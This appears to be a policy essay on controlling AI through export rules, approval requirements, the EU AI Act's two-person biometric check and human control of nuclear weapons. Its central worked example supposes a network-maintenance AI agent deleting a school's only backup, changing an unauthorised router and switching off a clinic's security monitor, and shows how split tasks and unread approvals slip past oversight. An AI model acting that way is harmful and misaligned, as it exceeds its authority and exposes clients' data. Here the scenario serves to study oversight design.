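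### Restricting software

Chip smuggling is hard to hide partly because chips are heavy and use a lot of power. The 50,000 chips that Nvidia's auditors could not initially find would fill about 6,250 servers, weighing roughly 800 tonnes. By contrast, the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, take up one terabyte. Someone could carry them on a pocket-sized drive or send them abroad in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

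Copying a model also leaves the original in place, so an auditor cannot detect it by counting, as they could with missing servers. None of the customs figures, electricity estimates or warehouse visits that exposed suspicious chip sales would reveal the copying.

A developer can keep its weights secret and let customers use the model only through its own servers. It then has a log of every request and can cut off a customer at once, which no chip exporter can do after delivery. But like the data centres, it has to work out who the customer is. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI and Google served Singaporean subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which was legal. When the Commerce Department demanded licences for foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026, Anthropic could not tell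 which users were foreign, so it shut out everyone.

Customers can also lie about who they are. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude so that it could train its own models on the answers. That averages about 1,160 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts could pass as ordinary busy users.

The Atlantic Council compares this with the spyware trade, where companies set up subsidiaries abroad to escape export controls at home. It recommends that governments require AI resellers and business customers to disclose their real owners, and that they track the people who run restricted companies as well as the companies' names. Disclosure would make it harder to hide behind a Singaporean subsidiary, but it would not restrict access to a model whose weights are already public, because anyone can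 run a copy without becoming a customer.

Timing therefore matters more for software than for chips. If officials discover chip smuggling late, they can still stop the next shipment, and the smuggled chips will eventually wear out. A leaked model keeps working indefinitely without further deliveries. To keep a model from someone, officials have to act before its weights leak, by controlling who can access them and how well the developer protects them.

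## Both kinds of rule applied to one AI agent

Suppose a company maintains computer networks for a school, a clinic and many other small clients. Its AI agent finds and repairs faults, for example by correcting a router's settings or installing an update. The agent makes 500 changes a day. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

Three short rules could govern it:

- *Action ban*: the agent must not change a system whose owner has not authorised it to do so.
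- *Autonomy limit*: a human must approve every change before the agent makes it.
- *Combined rule*: a human must approve a change before the agent makes it if the change is on a list of hard-to-reverse changes.

The list has four entries:

| Listed change | Why it is hard to reverse | Number a day |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting data or backups, except temporary files | No other copy may exist | 2 |
| Giving someone administrator rights | They may misuse the rights before anyone withdraws them | 4 |
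| Replacing a device's built-in software | A failed installation can leave the device unable to start | 6 |
| Changing the connection through which the agent reaches a network | The agent can lock itself out, and someone then has to travel to the site | 8 |

A human therefore has to approve 20 of the 500 changes. Network engineers know the danger in the last entry well. In October 2021 a faulty maintenance command cut Facebook off from the internet. The outage lasted about six hours, partly because engineers had to get into its data centres in person.

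The combined rule roughly matches A3, the middle level in Zheng and colleagues' scale of allowed autonomy. They expect most real applications to operate at A3 or below.

### An approver who reads nothing

One day the agent makes two bad changes. It alters the settings of a telephone company's router in the clinic, and it deletes the school's only backup. The approver accepts every request that day without reading them.

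The action ban forbids the change to the router, whether or not the approver allowed it. It permits the deletion, because the school has authorised the agent to work on its servers. An inspector can find the violation by comparing the agent's log with the clients' contracts, though the telephone company may complain before an inspector finds it.

The company has complied with the autonomy limit, because a human approved both changes. Reading 500 requests at one minute each would take 8 hours and 20 minutes. If the approver clicked through them in ten minutes, an inspector would see approvals 1.2 seconds apart and could guess that the approver hadn't read them. But a simple script could spread the approvals over the whole day.

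Under the combined rule, the approver receives the deletion request but not the router change, which anyone could reverse. He now gets 20 requests, which take 20 minutes at the same pace, but an eight-hour day would allow 24 minutes for each. He can still accept them unread, but the company can no longer blame a lack of time. An inspector could test whether he reads them by planting errors, like the forged invoices in the payment agent's queue.

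### A task divided among several agents

The school can also lose its backup without anyone asking to delete it. One agent frees space on the school's server by moving the backup to a folder for temporary files. That night, a second agent empties the temporary folders, as it does on every network.

The action ban permits both steps because the school authorised both agents. The autonomy limit requires a human to review both requests, but they arrive hours apart and each looks harmless, so even a careful approver would probably accept them. Under the combined rule, no human reviews either request, because moving a file is easy to reverse and the list exempts temporary files. An inspector who reads either agent's log will find only permitted changes, and has to trace the backup through both logs to see what went wrong.

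Rating each agent's risk would not necessarily reveal such a chain. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. An agent scores 1 on reversibility if people can fully undo its actions, 2 if they can partly undo them, and 3 if they cannot or if the effects cascade. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest risk tier, and a group of agents takes the tier of its riskiest member.

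Both of the company's agents would be in the top tier, because an agent that works on other organisations' systems scores 3 for its reach. They would get the strictest controls, such as third-party validation, but their tier would be the same whether or not one agent could delete what the other had moved. ARC's tier also applies to the whole agent, while the combined rule applies to each change, so each agent would be in the top tier even while restarting a printer.

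### A model that works ten times faster

The company then installs a model that works ten times as fast, and takes on enough new clients to keep it busy. At one minute per request, the daily workload changes like this:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 500 | 5,000 |
| Review time under the action ban | None | None |
| Review time under the autonomy limit | 8 hours 20 minutes | 83 hours 20 minutes |
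| Review time under the combined rule | 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Under the autonomy limit, the company would need more than ten full-time approvers. Under the combined rule, it would still need only one person, but that person could not keep up after another increase of the same size. The list cuts the number of requests by a factor of 25, so an agent making 50,000 changes a day would still send the approver 2,000 requests, which would take over 33 hours to read.

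The action ban needs no approvers, but a faster agent has more chances to break it. If the agent is wrong about who owns a system once in 10,000 changes, it breaks the ban every 20 days with the old model and every two days with the new one. The inspector also has ten times as many log entries to search.

Speed also makes reversible changes more dangerous. If the agent sends out a faulty setting for an hour before anyone notices, the old model will have reached about 21 devices and the new one about 208. Someone can restore each device, but the clients lose their connections in the meantime. Liu and colleagues recommend reassessing an agent whenever its capabilities change, but none of their twelve dimensions measures speed, so the new model could get the same rating as the old one.

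### A harm nobody listed

The clinic complains that its network is slow. The agent finds that a security monitor, which checks traffic for intruders, is causing the delay, and switches the monitor off. Anyone could switch it back on with one click, but that night, while it is still off, a hacker copies the patients' records, which can't be undone.

The action ban permits the repair because the clinic authorised the agent to work on its network. The combined rule permits it because the list doesn't mention security monitors. Under either rule, an inspector would find an accurate log entry and no violation. Only the autonomy limit requires a human to see the change first. An attentive approver would probably refuse it, but the approver who reads nothing would let it through.

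### What the drafters would have to rewrite

| Event | Action ban | Autonomy limit | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver reads nothing | Nothing | Define real review and require tests with planted errors | The same, for far fewer requests |
| Task divided among agents | Add a ban on destroying a client's last copy of its data | Show related requests together | List the result, such as losing the last copy, and count all agents' steps together |
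| Faster model | Nothing | Limit the agent's speed or exempt some changes | Require approval for changes to many devices at once |
| Unlisted harm | Add a ban on switching off security monitors | Nothing | Add security monitors to the list |

The combined rule needs the most rewriting, mostly additions to the list. The drafters could avoid some of these additions by reversing the list to name the changes that don't need approval and sending everything else to a human. If the list covered 450 of the 500 daily changes, the approver would get 50 requests. Switching off the security monitor would need approval unless somebody had listed it as harmless. If the drafters overlooked a change, the result would usually be a minute of review instead of the loss of the patients' records. With the faster model, though, the approver would again get 500 requests a day, as many as under the original autonomy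 limit.

The company can also shorten the original list by making changes easier to reverse. Many routers can restore their old settings automatically unless an engineer confirms the new ones within a few minutes. If the agent always used this function, it would be very unlikely to lock itself out, and eight of the 20 daily changes would no longer need approval.

Neither list protects the telephone company's router, because changes to its settings are easy to reverse. To protect the router, the company would also need the action ban, which takes none of the approver's time.

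### Two people for each biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a combined rule for *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people without their active involvement, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. In the copy of the text from Blue Note Logic, a compliance company, the organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with suitable skills, training and authority have each checked and confirmed it.

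Software in a shopping centre may compare visitors' faces with photographs of known thieves without anyone's approval, but if it finds a match, the guards may not stop the visitor until two people have confirmed it. The two-person requirement is already part of the Act, but companies don't have to obey it yet, because the 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

Whether the two checks apply depends largely on the word "remote". The European Commission says a face-recognition camera that looks for banned fans at a stadium entrance is not remote, because people actively step in front of it. The stadium could therefore turn a fan away without the two checks, but would presumably need them if a camera picked the same fan out of the crowd. The European Commission also excludes police software that sorts the faces in crime-scene footage without identifying anyone.

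The Act also lets police, border and asylum authorities skip the two checks where EU or national law considers them disproportionate. A wrong match by these authorities can do some of the worst damage, because it may lead to an arrest or a deportation. Police generally need prior approval for live identification in public places, but this does not replace the two checks, because a judge who approves a search before it begins cannot catch a wrong match. Police may also start without approval if urgency makes it impossible to get beforehand, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*, a law firm's copy of one of the Act's explanatory notes.

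Two checkers are much better than one only if they make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms one false match in ten, independently of the other, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred. In practice they look at the same blurred picture and know what the software concluded, so they will probably make many of the same mistakes. According to another of the Act's explanatory notes, it can be enough for the system to log the two checks automatically. An inspector might then be able to see who made each check and when, but not how carefully they did it.

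### Human control of nuclear weapons

American law on nuclear weapons also ties the human's role to a named action, but loosely. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year, which is in force, makes it US policy that AI should not undermine the principle that carrying out a president's decision on using nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions" (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, in AGORA, a database of AI laws).

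The section sets no penalty. Its wording about human actions covers the steps that carry out the president's decision, such as officers turning launch keys, but not the information that leads to it. Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as ensuring that final authorisation stays "firmly under human control", which is stronger than the section's wording.

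Congress is considering a firmer rule. A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 act would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The ban is not yet law. As of mid-October, the full House had passed its own version of the act, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

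The committee's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill bans AI from the decision to launch a nuclear weapon and bans autonomous weapons from using lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the same phrase from the committee's draft.

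The nuclear ban covers one decision and does not use levels. The other ban depends on two "levels of human judgment", but the bill defines them by the risk a weapon poses to people if it malfunctions. Level 1 means little or no risk, and level 2 means moderate or high risk. A commander who knows that a drone is level 2 still does not know whether a person has to choose each target. The committee's draft adds some detail, including a way for operators to intervene and records of how a weapon selected its targets.

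In the best-known international statement, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary of the meeting made the same point. Biden's national security adviser said that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The one-sentence statement is not a treaty and includes no definitions or means of checking compliance.

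Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists similar commitments by Britain, France, Russia, India and Pakistan. The nuclear states have not agreed on definitions and are not holding talks on how to enforce the principle. Their wording also differs in what it puts under human control:

| Text | What stays under human control |
|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision |
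| US–China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Section 1638, for fiscal year 2025 | Actions that carry out the president's decision |
| US report, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" decisions to start or stop using them |
| Senate committee's draft, June 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate one |

Suppose an AI system mistakes a satellite launch for an attack, and the president, with only a few minutes to respond, orders a strike. This is consistent with the US–China statement because a human made the decision. The 2022 wording would also have required human control over the warning.

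### What a named action settles

Tying the human's role to a named action avoids much of the argument about levels of autonomy. Two inspectors might disagree about which of the five user roles describes the network agent, but to apply the combined rule they only need to know whether the agent deleted a backup and whether a human approved the deletion first. The United States and China likewise did not have to agree on how autonomous the rest of their forces may be. The Geneva text on autonomous weapons also combines the two kinds of rule, but it defines the weapons it covers by their autonomy, so the experts had to argue about the word "identify".

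Some of the argument shifts to how to classify the action. People can still disagree about whether moving a backup to a temporary folder is the first step in deleting it, whether a camera at a gate is remote, or whether a warning is part of a decision.

The rule also depends on who writes the list. The network company would be tempted to leave out frequent changes, because each one takes up its time. Dropping the entry on connections would remove 40% of the approver's work. In another U.S. Senate bill of June 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed that the defence secretary designate the "high-consequence" uses of AI. These would have to include uses in nuclear command, but the secretary would otherwise largely decide what the restrictions on the secretary's own department cover. Gillibrand also wanted to ban the use of AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee left that ban out, according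 to the Arms Control Association. Under the committee's draft, AI could therefore help choose the targets in a plan that the president approves.

Exemptions can also narrow a list. The Coons–Reed bill exempts cyber capabilities "reasonably judged to be non-lethal" from its reviews, so a military version of the network agent would probably not be reviewed. The bill also lets the defence secretary exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors, if a review finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days.

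That makes sense if people supervise weapons only because the weapons are unreliable. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), a summary by Senator Slotkin's office of another bill, instead argues that some decisions must stay with humans "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". On that view, better AI is no reason to shorten the list.

Even a good list doesn't ensure that the review is real. A House bill of July 2026 addresses this problem in one weak way and one strong way. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill would make any intentionally lethal use of an AI weapon subject to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the word "or", the weakest of these would be enough, and oversight could mean watching a screen. But commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets against a source that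 doesn't use AI, which would give them a basis for disagreeing with the AI.

The network company could adopt the same requirement. Before accepting a deletion, the approver would look at the server itself instead of relying on the agent's description. If that took ten minutes per request, he could check all 20 listed changes in 3 hours and 20 minutes. Checking all 500 changes would take more than 83 hours a day.
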